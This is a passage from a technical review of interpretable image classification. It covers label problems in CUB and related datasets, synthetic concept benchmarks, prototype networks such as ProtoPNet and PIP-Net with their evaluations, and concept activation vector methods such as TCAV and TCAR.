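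The vote was meant to remove noise from the concept labels, but it also gave each species its own distinct list of concepts. A classifier that received those lists could identify every bird by lookup, so Saralajew and colleagues left the shared labels out of the experiment. Including them would have given a very different answer.

Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the centre of a reference band, not as the most that an honest concept model can achieve, because the number could be too low for two reasons. The image-level labels contain errors, so a model that classified a bird's crown more accurately than the worker did would have better information. The labels are also binary, so they cannot record differences of degree. Two species may both have a "yellow belly", one pale and the other bright, and a model can express that difference with concept scores of 0.6 and 0.9.

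The experiment may also underestimate how well labelled attributes can identify species for two other reasons. Its training set held 4,796 photographs, or about 24 per species, which is few for learning 200 classes from noisy lists. It also used only the 112 concepts kept after processing, and some of the 200 discarded attributes might help identify the species that have them. A concept model with 45% accuracy would therefore be no cause for suspicion, but 75% would be a reason to ask where the rest of the information comes from. Saralajew and colleagues go on to investigate this with trained models.

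### Errors in the species labels

The species labels also contain mistakes. Experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology checked all of CUB for Van Horn and colleagues and found 494 photographs labelled with the wrong species. Of these, 252 showed birds outside the dataset's 200 species, and 242 belonged in another of its classes. Van Horn and colleagues report an error rate of about 4.4%, although 494 out of 11,788 is 4.2%.

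For concept models, one wrong species label can produce many wrong concept labels. Every image labelled as a given species gets the same 112 concept labels, so a model that correctly describes a mislabelled bird is marked wrong on every concept where the bird's true species differs from the labelled one.

The choice of photographs is also skewed. Van Horn and colleagues had experts label the raw Flickr results for 40 of the species and found that the workers had thrown out an average of 11.6% of the correct photographs of a species, most often the difficult ones. The birds in CUB are therefore probably easier to see than those someone would photograph with a phone. Caltech also warns on the dataset's web page that CUB's test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, the large collection on which researchers usually train a network before adapting it to birds. Koh and colleagues used a network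 trained on ImageNet.

In experiments by Van Horn and colleagues, label errors in the training set did little harm to accuracy, but errors in the test set noticeably distorted its measurement. A difference of one or two points between two models on CUB is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

### Labels in other datasets

Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, has the most detailed labels of the datasets discussed here. *Network Dissection* (2017) assembled it from five existing collections of scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures to find out which concepts the units of a trained network respond to. It is a probe dataset, used to examine networks rather than train them. Most labels apply to individual pixels, though textures and scenes have one label for the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black" for one on a black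 cat's leg.

People labelled the objects and parts in Broden's source collections, but a program assigned every pixel one of eleven colour names. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counts 1,197 labelled classes, after dropping labels with fewer than 10 samples. Pixel labels can show whether a unit responds in the right place, which a label for a whole photograph cannot. They also take far more work per image, which is presumably why Broden reuses existing collections.

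The other relevant datasets have coarser labels. For each dataset, the last two columns of the table give the number of papers that used it, out of the 123 that Skirzyński and colleagues examined, and the problems they found with its concept labels.

| Dataset | Images | Concepts | What one label describes | Papers | Problems with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 | 312 | one photograph, or one species after the vote | 72 | noisy, missing, subjective |
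| Animals with Attributes 2 | 37,322 | 85 | one animal species | 22 | noisy, missing |
| CelebA | 202,599 | 40 | one photograph of a face | 21 | noisy, subjective |
| Derm7pt | 2,022 | 7 | one skin lesion | 10 | subjective |
| Knee X-rays | 36,369 | 10 | one knee at one visit | 6 | missing; noise not checked |

Animals with Attributes 2 has the same weakness as the processed version of CUB, and it has no image-level labels to use instead. Every zebra image is labelled as having stripes, even if the photograph doesn't show them. CUB's original files include a table in a similar format. The readme file, a copy of which shiyegao posted in *cub200*, describes the table as giving the percentage of the time that a person judged each attribute present in each species. These percentages would preserve the 35 out of 60 from the invented example, which the majority vote reduces to "yes".

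CelebA and Derm7pt cannot share concept labels across a class in this way. In CelebA, the same person may smile in one photograph and not in another. The task in Derm7pt is to classify a lesion as melanoma or not, so labels shared by class would repeat the diagnosis. Its seven concepts are patterns, such as a network of pigment, that doctors look for with a magnifying instrument, and a wrong concept could affect a patient. Skirzyński and colleagues object that correcting a concept has no clear practical purpose in CelebA, where a common task is to predict from other facial attributes whether a face is attractive.

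The knee X-rays come from a study of arthritis in 4,172 patients. According to Koh and colleagues, two radiologists graded the overall severity and the narrowing of the joint space, with a procedure for settling the more important disagreements. For the remaining concepts, such as bone spurs, there was only one reader, as in CUB, but that reader was an expert radiologist.

Although experts assigned the labels, they have a problem much like the one in CUB. The study recorded these remaining concepts only for patients who had reached grade 2 arthritis in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues followed earlier researchers and set them to zero for everyone else. For those other patients, "no bone spur" means that nobody recorded an answer, and the label follows from the grade that the model is supposed to predict. Because of these zeros, the concepts could not separate most grade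 0 knees from grade 1 knees. Koh and colleagues noticed this and merged the two grades, but the zeros remain in the data. A model can therefore still learn to label a mild-looking knee as having no spurs without detecting whether spurs are present.

### Synthetic data with known concepts

Labelling a dataset with 100 concepts costs about 100 times as much as labelling it with one, and the existing datasets have faults that nobody can measure exactly. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore wrote programs that generate images with their true concept labels. Their first benchmark consists of cartoon robots of two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. Each robot has nine body parts, and each part has two basic forms, such as a square or round head. The researchers choose the rule that determines a robot's type from its body parts, so they know which concepts matter. They can also hide a concept, add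 label errors or blur the image without changing anything else.

In their main demonstration, they gave a concept bottleneck model the seven concepts that the rule used. It classified 84.5% of the robots correctly, against 88% for an ordinary network without concepts. With the true concept values in place of its predictions, it reached 92%. They then simulated annotators who had seen only some of the robots. The feet come in ten shapes, five pointed and five flat, and the training images showed six of them. The simulated annotators listed those six shapes as separate concepts and missed the general one, pointed or flat.

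With this list, the model reached only 85.7% accuracy even after all concepts were corrected, below the ordinary network. Accuracy fell mainly on the 40% of test robots whose feet had an unfamiliar shape. The corrected model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Corrections could not indicate that a foot was pointed, because the list had no concept for that. Three other kinds of concept model, which are more elaborate and can pass on image information outside the listed concepts, did not beat the ordinary network either. A bird model without "black collar" in its concept list could fail in the same way, but CUB provides no way to confirm the cause.

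Label quality mattered even more in another demonstration, where CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, labelled the concepts in place of people. The bottleneck model trained on these labels classified 71.9% of the robots correctly, but correcting all its concepts lowered accuracy to 53.6%, little better than chance. To find out why, the researchers replaced each concept score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, so that 0.8 became 1, and accuracy dropped by a similar amount. The model had been relying on information about the robot's type in the exact scores, a case of leakage.

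They also compared corrections from a simulated expert and a language model. Each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections recovered 42% of the possible improvement and the language model's only 11%. The expert's errors were spread evenly, whereas the language model guessed at whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Average concept accuracy, which papers on CUB usually report, does not show this kind of difference.

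In the second benchmark, a model checks Sudoku boards with handwritten digits. Each of the 27 concepts is whether a particular row, column or block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. The model may pass uncertain boards to a person but must be right on 99% of the boards it decides itself. On clear images, the ordinary network could decide 2.6% of the boards to this standard, while the basic concept bottleneck model decided about 80%.

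Small errors add up quickly in such a task. If each concept is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error on a board is

$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^{27},$$

which is 24% for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 56% for $\epsilon = 0.03$. Skirzyński and colleagues saw about this much change when they reduced the resolution. Each concept detector became only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half, and the bottleneck model now decided 59% of the boards.

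The researchers intend these benchmarks for diagnosing models, not for ranking them, and warn that the absolute figures may be better than those on real tasks. A generated robot's foot is either pointed or flat, so people cannot disagree about it as they do about whether a bird's belly is red or rufous. Researchers can use the robots to study how a missing concept or a bad label affects a model, but people still have to look at the photographs in CUB to estimate how common such faults are there.

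## How prototype networks compare image patches with training examples

Prototype networks learn from class labels alone, such as species names, so nobody has to label features such as belly colour. *This Looks Like That*, by Chen and colleagues, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet. Most later prototype networks modify it.

### From a photograph to a species score

ProtoPNet converts each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of 49 embedding vectors, and every prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues give each species ten prototypes, so their network for the 200 species in CUB has 2,000 prototypes.

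The network then computes the squared distance $d^2$ between each prototype $p$ and the vector $z$ at each grid position, and converts it into a similarity score:

$$d^2 = \sum_k (z_k - p_k)^2, \qquad s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and natural logarithms, an exact match gets the maximum score of 9.21, a squared distance of 0.1 gives $\log(1.1/0.1001) \approx 2.40$, and a squared distance of 2 gives $\log(3/2.0001) \approx 0.41$.

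The similarity score rises steeply as the distance approaches zero. A match at a squared distance of 0.001 scores 6.81, about as much as 17 matches at a squared distance of 2 combined. A patch whose embedding is nearly identical to a prototype can therefore dominate the total score for a species.

Each prototype now has 49 similarity scores, and the network keeps only the highest. For a prototype of a Blue Jay's head, this is the score of the best match anywhere in the photograph. The species score is a weighted sum of these highest scores. If Blue Jay had only two prototypes, a head and a wing, with squared distances of 0.1 and 2 from their best-matching patches and a weight of 1 each, its score would be $2.40 + 0.41 = 2.81$.

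In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a head prototype from its own species and 1.447 against one from a Brewer's sparrow. With the same $\epsilon$, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

To show the match to a person, software enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the region with the highest scores. It does the same for the training image that the prototype comes from.

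*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of open problems, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable. The network's last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but whether the prototypes are meaningful depends on what the network learns.

### How training places the prototypes

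Training has three stages. In the first, the computer adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together while the final weights stay fixed. For the Blue Jay score, the ten Blue Jay prototypes have weight 1 and all others have weight −0.5. Besides the usual penalty for wrong predictions, Chen and colleagues add a cluster cost and a separation cost:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{p \in P_{y_i}}\; \min_{z \in x_i} \|z - p\|^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{p \notin P_{y_i}}\; \min_{z \in x_i} \|z - p\|^2$$

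Here $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for the species in photograph $i$, and $z$ runs over the photograph's 49 vectors. Lowering the cluster cost brings at least one patch of each Blue Jay photograph close to at least one Blue Jay prototype. Lowering the separation cost moves even the closest patch away from the 1,990 prototypes of other species.

Neither the cluster cost nor the separation cost refers to body parts. The cluster cost is low once one of the ten prototypes matches, so it does not make the other nine represent different parts of the bird. The separation cost can also penalise a sensible prototype. Huang, Xue and colleagues, in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, describe a Chipping Sparrow prototype that tends to match the wing but must not match the nearly identical wing of a Field Sparrow.

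After the first stage, a prototype is still a vector that need not correspond to any picture. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest patch embedding from the training photographs of the same species:

$$p \leftarrow \arg\min_{z} \|z - p\|$$

From then on, the prototype is exactly the embedding at one position in one training photograph, which software can display.

Moving the prototypes could change predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the winning species has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per species, the correct species' score can fall by at most $10\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, where $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. This bound is more than 6.9 for every allowed $\delta$. A rival's score can rise by as much, so the guarantee applies only with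 a lead of about 14 points or more. In the paper's worked example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head match contributes 6.5 points, so the theorem probably covers only very confident predictions.

The third stage readjusts the final weights and pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "it resembles a bunting, so it is less likely to be a jay". However, Huang and colleagues found that the adjustment makes some weights between a species and its own prototypes negative. A closer resemblance to one of those prototypes then lowers that species' score when it should raise it.

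On cropped CUB photographs, the original ProtoPNet classified between 76.1% and 80.2% of birds correctly, depending on the convolutional network it was built on. The same networks without prototypes scored between 74.6% and 82.3%, and adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. Summing the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%. Later prototype networks exceed these figures.

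### Decision trees, shared prototypes and transformers

A person cannot comfortably inspect two thousand prototypes. ProtoTree, from *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), puts prototypes at the forks of a decision tree and needs about a tenth as many. The prototypes present in a photograph of a Blue Jay, for example, determine its route through the tree, and this route serves as the explanation for its classification.

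The ProtoTree paper reports higher accuracy for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet on CUB. When Huang and colleagues reran both on the same five base networks, ProtoTree reached 68.7% to 73.2% and ProtoPNet 78.0% to 80.2%. ProtoTree reached 82.2% with a base network first trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of species photographs, so its reported advantage may come largely from that earlier training.

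ProtoPool lets species share prototypes. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) give each species a fixed number of slots. Each slot starts with a mixture of all available prototypes, and training gradually narrows the mixture to one prototype.

ProtoPool also changes the similarity score by subtracting a prototype's average similarity over the grid from its maximum, which favours prototypes that match one place over those that match the whole image. If one of the 49 positions scores 2.40 and the other 48 score 0.41, the result is about 1.95. If all 49 score 2.40, the result is zero.

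*PIP-Net* (2023) treats each channel of the embedding grid as a prototype instead of storing prototype vectors. It makes the channel values at every position add up to 1, which encourages each patch to belong to a single prototype. The network is also trained to assign corresponding patches in two altered versions of each photograph to the same prototype. This is meant to bring its measure of similarity closer to a person's.

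The final weights in PIP-Net cannot be negative, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class. The network can also abstain when an image contains too little of what it has learned to recognise.

ProtoViT replaces the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information across them. Each prototype consists of several parts that can shift relative to one another, so it can adapt when a bird turns or stretches its neck. The number of parts can also vary. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* that ProtoViT generally performs better than earlier prototype networks.

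### Patches that are close in the network but look different

All these explanations assume that patches with similar embeddings also look similar to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) argues that patches that look similar to a person must also have similar embeddings, and tests both assumptions with ProtoPNets trained on CUB.

The "head on stomach" test used a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. The aim was to find a small change to the pixels, limited to about 3% of the brightness range, that would move the best match elsewhere. In one example, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach with a higher score than it had given the real head. The photograph looked the same to a person, and the species prediction remained correct.

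The researchers tested the attack on 200 correctly classified photographs. For each photograph, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes to another place, and counted the attack as successful if at least one moved. It succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with one network and 93.0% with another.

People are unlikely to edit bird photographs in this way, and deliberately designed noise can mislead almost any deep network. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this result is not very surprising. Their second test is more worrying because it uses ordinary JPEG compression.

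Researchers heavily compressed all the training photographs of a randomly chosen half of the 200 bird species, creating a difference that might arise if the pictures came from two sources. When they compressed the test photographs of those species in the same way, the networks classified 80.2% to 82.1% of test photographs correctly, compared with 75.8% to 79.6% after ordinary training, presumably because the compression revealed which half of the species a bird belonged to.

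On uncompressed test photographs, accuracy fell to between 44.8% and 49.6%. The photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so accuracy on the affected species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. The similarity scores of the best-matching prototypes also dropped sharply, and other prototypes often became the best matches.

The explanations did not reveal that the scores depended heavily on compression marks that are hard to see. A person shown a bird's head beside a similar head from the training set would conclude that the head mattered. Like a heat map, a pair of pictures does not show which property mattered. To address this, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a further explanation for each prototype.

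Hoffmann and colleagues also tried to fix both problems. Training on deliberately disturbed images reduced the success rate of the head-on-stomach attack to 34.0% and 27.0% in two networks, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% in one and from 79.6% to 58.8% in the other. The fix for compression reduced accuracy much less. When they compressed a random half of the training images regardless of species, the networks classified 76.3% to 77.7% of uncompressed photographs correctly, and the similarity scores became less erratic. However, this fix works only if the developer already suspects that compression is affecting the network.

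### What lies behind a box on the bird's head

ProtoPNet draws its box on the assumption that each grid cell describes the corresponding part of the photograph. But as with Grad-CAM, a cell's vector can depend on much more of the image. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) argue that this makes the heat maps misleading in ProtoPNet and the models based on it.

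Projection doesn't solve the problem because it ties the prototype to one grid position in a complete training photograph, while the viewer sees only a cropped rectangle. The vector at that position may also contain information about the branch or the rest of the bird, which the crop leaves out.

Huang and colleagues looked for signs that deep layers lose information about position. They measured how similar every grid position was to every other in an early layer and in a late layer, then compared the two sets of similarities. In one network, the sets agreed by only 12.4% on their measure. Some disagreement would be expected even if the late layer preserved position perfectly, because two patches of different colours may belong to the same body part. The low figure is therefore only indirect evidence that the late layer loses information about position.

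Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, replaced the enlarged grid with a method that traces a prototype's similarity score back to the pixels. They then added noise outside the highlighted region and measured how much the score and the position of the match changed. If the highlight is correct, both should barely change. The results were mixed for all three networks, though best for PIP-Net. For ProtoPNet, the match depended on wider regions of the photograph than the highlight showed. Tracing a score back to pixels is a form of feature attribution, so a prototype explanation that uses it has the same difficulties.

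### Checking prototypes against labelled body parts

Consistency and stability scores use the part keypoints in CUB. For a given prototype and photograph, Huang and colleagues centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the best match and list the body parts whose keypoints fall inside. They repeat this for all test photographs of the prototype's species. If at least one part is inside the box in 80% or more of them, the prototype is consistent. For $M$ prototypes, where $a_{ij}$ is the share of photographs in which part $i$ falls inside the box of prototype $j$, the consistency score is

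$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\max_i a_{ij} \ge 0.8\big].$$

The stability score is the average share of photographs in which the list of parts in the box stays exactly the same after random noise is added. The table gives the range of results over five base networks, in per cent.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
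| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Network of Huang and colleagues | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

By this measure, more than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes do not consistently match the same body part. One prototype for the Yellow-billed Cuckoo matched the head in nearly every photograph, while another matched the wing, belly or feet in different photographs. Networks with higher accuracy generally scored higher on this measure too, which is some evidence against the idea that making a network interpretable must reduce its accuracy.

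Both scores have weaknesses. The box covers about a tenth of the image, and several keypoints lie close together on a bird's head, so a prototype can move from the beak to the eye and still count as consistent. The stability score depends only on whether the list of keypoints in the box changes when noise is added, so a prototype that always matches empty sky, which has no keypoints, would get a perfect score.

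Chen and colleagues reported that the patches nearest to a prototype generally all show the same thing. This is compatible with the low consistency scores, because Chen and colleagues looked only at the closest matches, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every test photograph of the species. A prototype's ten best matches can all be heads, even if it matches a wing in a photograph where the bird has turned away.

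The purity score in the original PIP-Net study has the same limitation, because it measures how well a prototype's image patches agree on an annotated body part over only the ten nearest training images. Schlinge and colleagues found that PIP-Net did notably worse when they measured agreement over the whole test set. The wider test is more relevant because a person who receives an explanation for a new photograph needs the prototype to keep its meaning there.

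Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets with 22 measures. PIP-Net did best overall. On CUB it classified 74.0% of bird images correctly, compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool, and it was the least affected by small changes in colour, noise and compression.

An average bird photograph also gave a noticeable score to far fewer prototypes in PIP-Net (68) than in ProtoPNet (1,348). These counts exaggerate how much more compact PIP-Net's explanation of a single species score is, because most of those prototypes have a weight near zero for that species. Based on the reported share of near-zero weights, a species score depends on about 14 prototypes on average in either network.

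Chen and colleagues suggested pruning the prototypes that respond to background. In a later comparison by Schlinge and colleagues, pruning removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy on CUB by one point. They conclude that the removed prototypes had helped with classification, but the drop is weak evidence because it is smaller than the variation between training runs. They also found that pruning hardly changed how much the prototypes overlapped with the background, which is a stronger reason to doubt the method.

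Part consistency was low for all three networks, with PIP-Net slightly ahead. But the researchers changed the formula to average over the body parts instead of taking the most frequent one. If the average includes all 15 parts, a prototype that landed on the beak and nothing else in every photograph would score 1/15, or about 7%. The low scores are therefore hard to interpret and not comparable with those of Huang and colleagues. The example pictures are easier to follow, since patches that supposedly matched the same prototype often seemed to show different things.

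The absolute accuracies call for some caution because they are about 5 to 10 points below those in the original papers. The researchers attribute this gap mainly to their changes in training. They also ran PIP-Net with a 7 by 7 grid of positions instead of the original 28 by 28, which made the comparison more uniform but put PIP-Net at a disadvantage.

Schlinge and colleagues could measure part consistency only on CUB, the only one of their four datasets with part annotations. The claim in *PIP-Net* that its prototypes correspond to object parts also relies on such annotations, although training does not. A hospital could train the same network on its own scans and get plausible prototypes, but without annotations it would have no comparable way to check whether each prototype consistently matches the same structure. Even with keypoints, it could confirm only where a prototype matches, not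 which property of the image produces the match.

### Attempts at repair

Huang and colleagues made two main changes to raise consistency and stability, neither of which needs part labels for training. First, they added a loss term that pushes the similarities between positions in the last layer to resemble those in an early layer, which preserves more information about position. Second, they let only a species' own prototypes contribute to its score, always with positive weights, so a Chipping Sparrow prototype can respond to a wing that Field Sparrows share without lowering the Field Sparrow score.

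These two changes explain only part of the improvement. With one base network, consistency rose from 15.1% for the original ProtoPNet to 70.6%, but a revised ProtoPNet without either change already reached 52.9%. That version used a different similarity function, new training settings and a loss term that makes a species' prototypes differ. TesNet, an earlier variant from which the researchers took the similarity function, scored 53.3%. Much of ProtoPNet's poor result therefore seems to come from design details that are fairly easy to change, rather than from the idea of comparing patches.

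*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* leaves a trained classifier unchanged and splits its final weights into prototypes by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of numbers with a few patterns that can only be added together. With three prototypes per class, the method scored 3.8 to 9.4 points higher on consistency than earlier networks across four base networks. Its prototypes come from the weights that compute the species score, which weakens Chen and colleagues' objection that prototypes found after training play no part in the computation and so may be unfaithful.

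LucidPPN is designed to separate colour from shape, so that an explanation can distinguish a match on a blue head from one on a crest. Keypoints cannot show whether a match depends on colour or shape. However, *OPAL* points out that LucidPPN relies on another model, PDiscoNet, to discover the body parts first, so errors in those parts could carry over into its prototypes.

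## Concept activation vectors, which test a trained network with labelled examples

Researchers can use labelled examples to test colour and shape separately. They show a trained network many blue things and many crests, then compare how its internal numbers change. The methods in this section do this without retraining the network, but their results depend heavily on the probe dataset they require.

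### Matching single units to labelled regions

*Network Dissection* tests the units of a convolutional layer one at a time. A unit is one channel of the layer's grid, so it produces a number at every position in the image. For each unit $k$, the method finds the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole Broden dataset. It then enlarges the unit's grid to the size of the photograph and marks the region above that level, $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the match between them is

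$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either. The unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04.

That threshold is low, since two regions of equal size need to overlap by only about 8% to meet it. But a high threshold would penalise a unit for marking so few pixels. A unit that marked 0.5% of all pixels, all of them inside a concept that covers 5%, would score only 0.1.

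The researchers checked the labels by asking people whether each one described the image patches that its unit responded to most strongly. They included only units that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple colours and textures. A unit that detects something absent from Broden gets a poor score even if people can easily tell what it detects.

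The researchers also tested whether single units match concepts more often than mixtures of units do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 numbers at each position of that last layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and the rest of the network could undo it and make the same predictions. Yet the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single units therefore match concepts far more often than random mixtures do, though a concept may still be spread over several units.

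### From example pictures to a direction

Kim and colleagues use Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to look for concepts in combinations of units. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score. She collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records their embeddings at one layer. She then fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets of embeddings. The concept activation vector $v$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

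Next, she takes photographs of zebras and asks how the zebra score would change if each embedding $h$ moved slightly in the direction of $v$:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{f_k(h + \epsilon v) - f_k(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla f_k(h) \cdot v$$

Here $f_k$ turns the embedding into the score of class $k$, and $\nabla f_k(h)$ is the gradient of that score with respect to the embedding. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs $X_k$ for which this derivative is positive:

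$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. A zebra photograph with gradient $(2, -1)$ has $S = 2 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, and another with gradient $(0.5, -1)$ has $S = 0.5 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.8 = -0.5$. One of the two derivatives is positive, so the TCAV score is one half.

Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class. The test checks whether a concept's effect is consistent, not whether it is important. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs would pass easily.

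On two widely used image classifiers, the method linked red to fire engines and stripes to zebras. It also found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron", and arms relevant to "dumbbell".

The most useful result came from a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to make the network give that sign less weight.

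### What the sign leaves out

The TCAV score uses only the sign of each derivative. In the example with two photographs, the average derivative is $-0.05$, so the concept slightly lowers the zebra score overall. If the first gradient were $(200, -100)$, its derivative would be 40 and the concept would have a large positive effect on average, but the TCAV score would still be one half. A class in which every derivative is 0.001 gets the maximum score of 1. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores size and say that another measure could include it.

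The problem is worst at the end of the network. If the class score is a weighted sum of the final embedding, as it is in many classifiers, the gradient is the same for every photograph. The derivative for a given concept is then also the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Ranking concepts by their scores at this layer would only split them into two groups.

### Captions written on the photographs

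Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a task where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one training set the caption always named the right class, and in the others each caption had a set probability of being replaced by a random word. They trained four networks at different levels of this noise. A network could learn to classify images by the object, the caption, or both.

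The researchers measured the network's accuracy on photographs without captions to find out whether it had learned to rely on the object or the caption. It should do well on these only if it relied on the object rather than the caption. They then computed one concept vector from pictures of each class and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption and others on the object. As the captions became less reliable, the accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the object rose.

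Fifty people on Mechanical Turk then judged heat maps of two of these networks, one trained with correct captions and one with random ones. The maps came from Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient. In each task, a person saw four photographs with their maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. Participants identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

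This is a bad result for heat maps, because the question was about location and the caption and the object occupy different parts of the picture. It is weaker evidence that TCAV helps people understand a network, because nobody in the experiment had to interpret a TCAV score. The researchers compared the scores directly with the truth, but tested the maps by how well people read them.

### Concepts that no single direction separates

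TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate embeddings with the concept from those without it. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue that there is no reason to expect a network's embeddings to be arranged this way, since the network wasn't trained on the concept.

Suppose the network places tigers at $(1, 1)$, zebras at $(-1, -1)$, lions at $(1, -1)$ and cows at $(-1, 1)$. A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but not the striped animals from the plain ones. To do that, a linear classifier $a \cdot h + b$ would have to be positive for both tigers and zebras, whose values sum to $2b$, and negative for both lions and cows, whose values also sum to $2b$. This is impossible because $2b$ can't be both positive and negative.

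Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a curved one, using a classifier based on an embedding's closeness to labelled examples. The concept's region can then consist of several separate clusters. Their score, TCAR, is the share of a class's photographs whose embeddings fall inside the region.

One test compared both scores with human labels for 112 bird concepts in the CUB dataset. For each pair of a species and a concept, it compared the score with the share of the species' photographs labelled as showing the concept. The correlation was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV. For example, TCAV wrongly linked American crows with yellow wings.

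This comparison favours TCAR because TCAR measures how often a concept seems to be present in a class, which is also what the human labels record. TCAV is supposed to measure whether the concept affects the prediction. TCAR's formula contains no derivative of the class score, so it does not measure this influence. If a network recognised black wings but ignored them when identifying crows, TCAR would be high even though a correct measure of influence would be zero.

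The CUB labels are also a problem, because Crabbé and van der Schaar prepared them with the same majority vote as Koh and colleagues. A region made of separate clusters could match the labels well by grouping species, which would not show that the network detects wing colour.

Even a good concept vector can be unreliable at detecting its concept. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured how far a transformer's embedding of each image patch points along a concept vector. At best, only about 40% of the patches labelled with a concept scored higher than 98% of unrelated patches. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the vector for "person" also responded to the dog. The very highest scores were much more reliable, and using only these to decide whether an image contained a concept worked clearly better than averaging over all patches.

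### Present in the embedding but not used

A linear classifier can find a concept in the embedding even if the network never uses that concept. TCAV's derivative is meant to detect this, because moving the embedding along an unused direction should leave the class score unchanged. This test works only if the vector represents the intended concept and nothing else.

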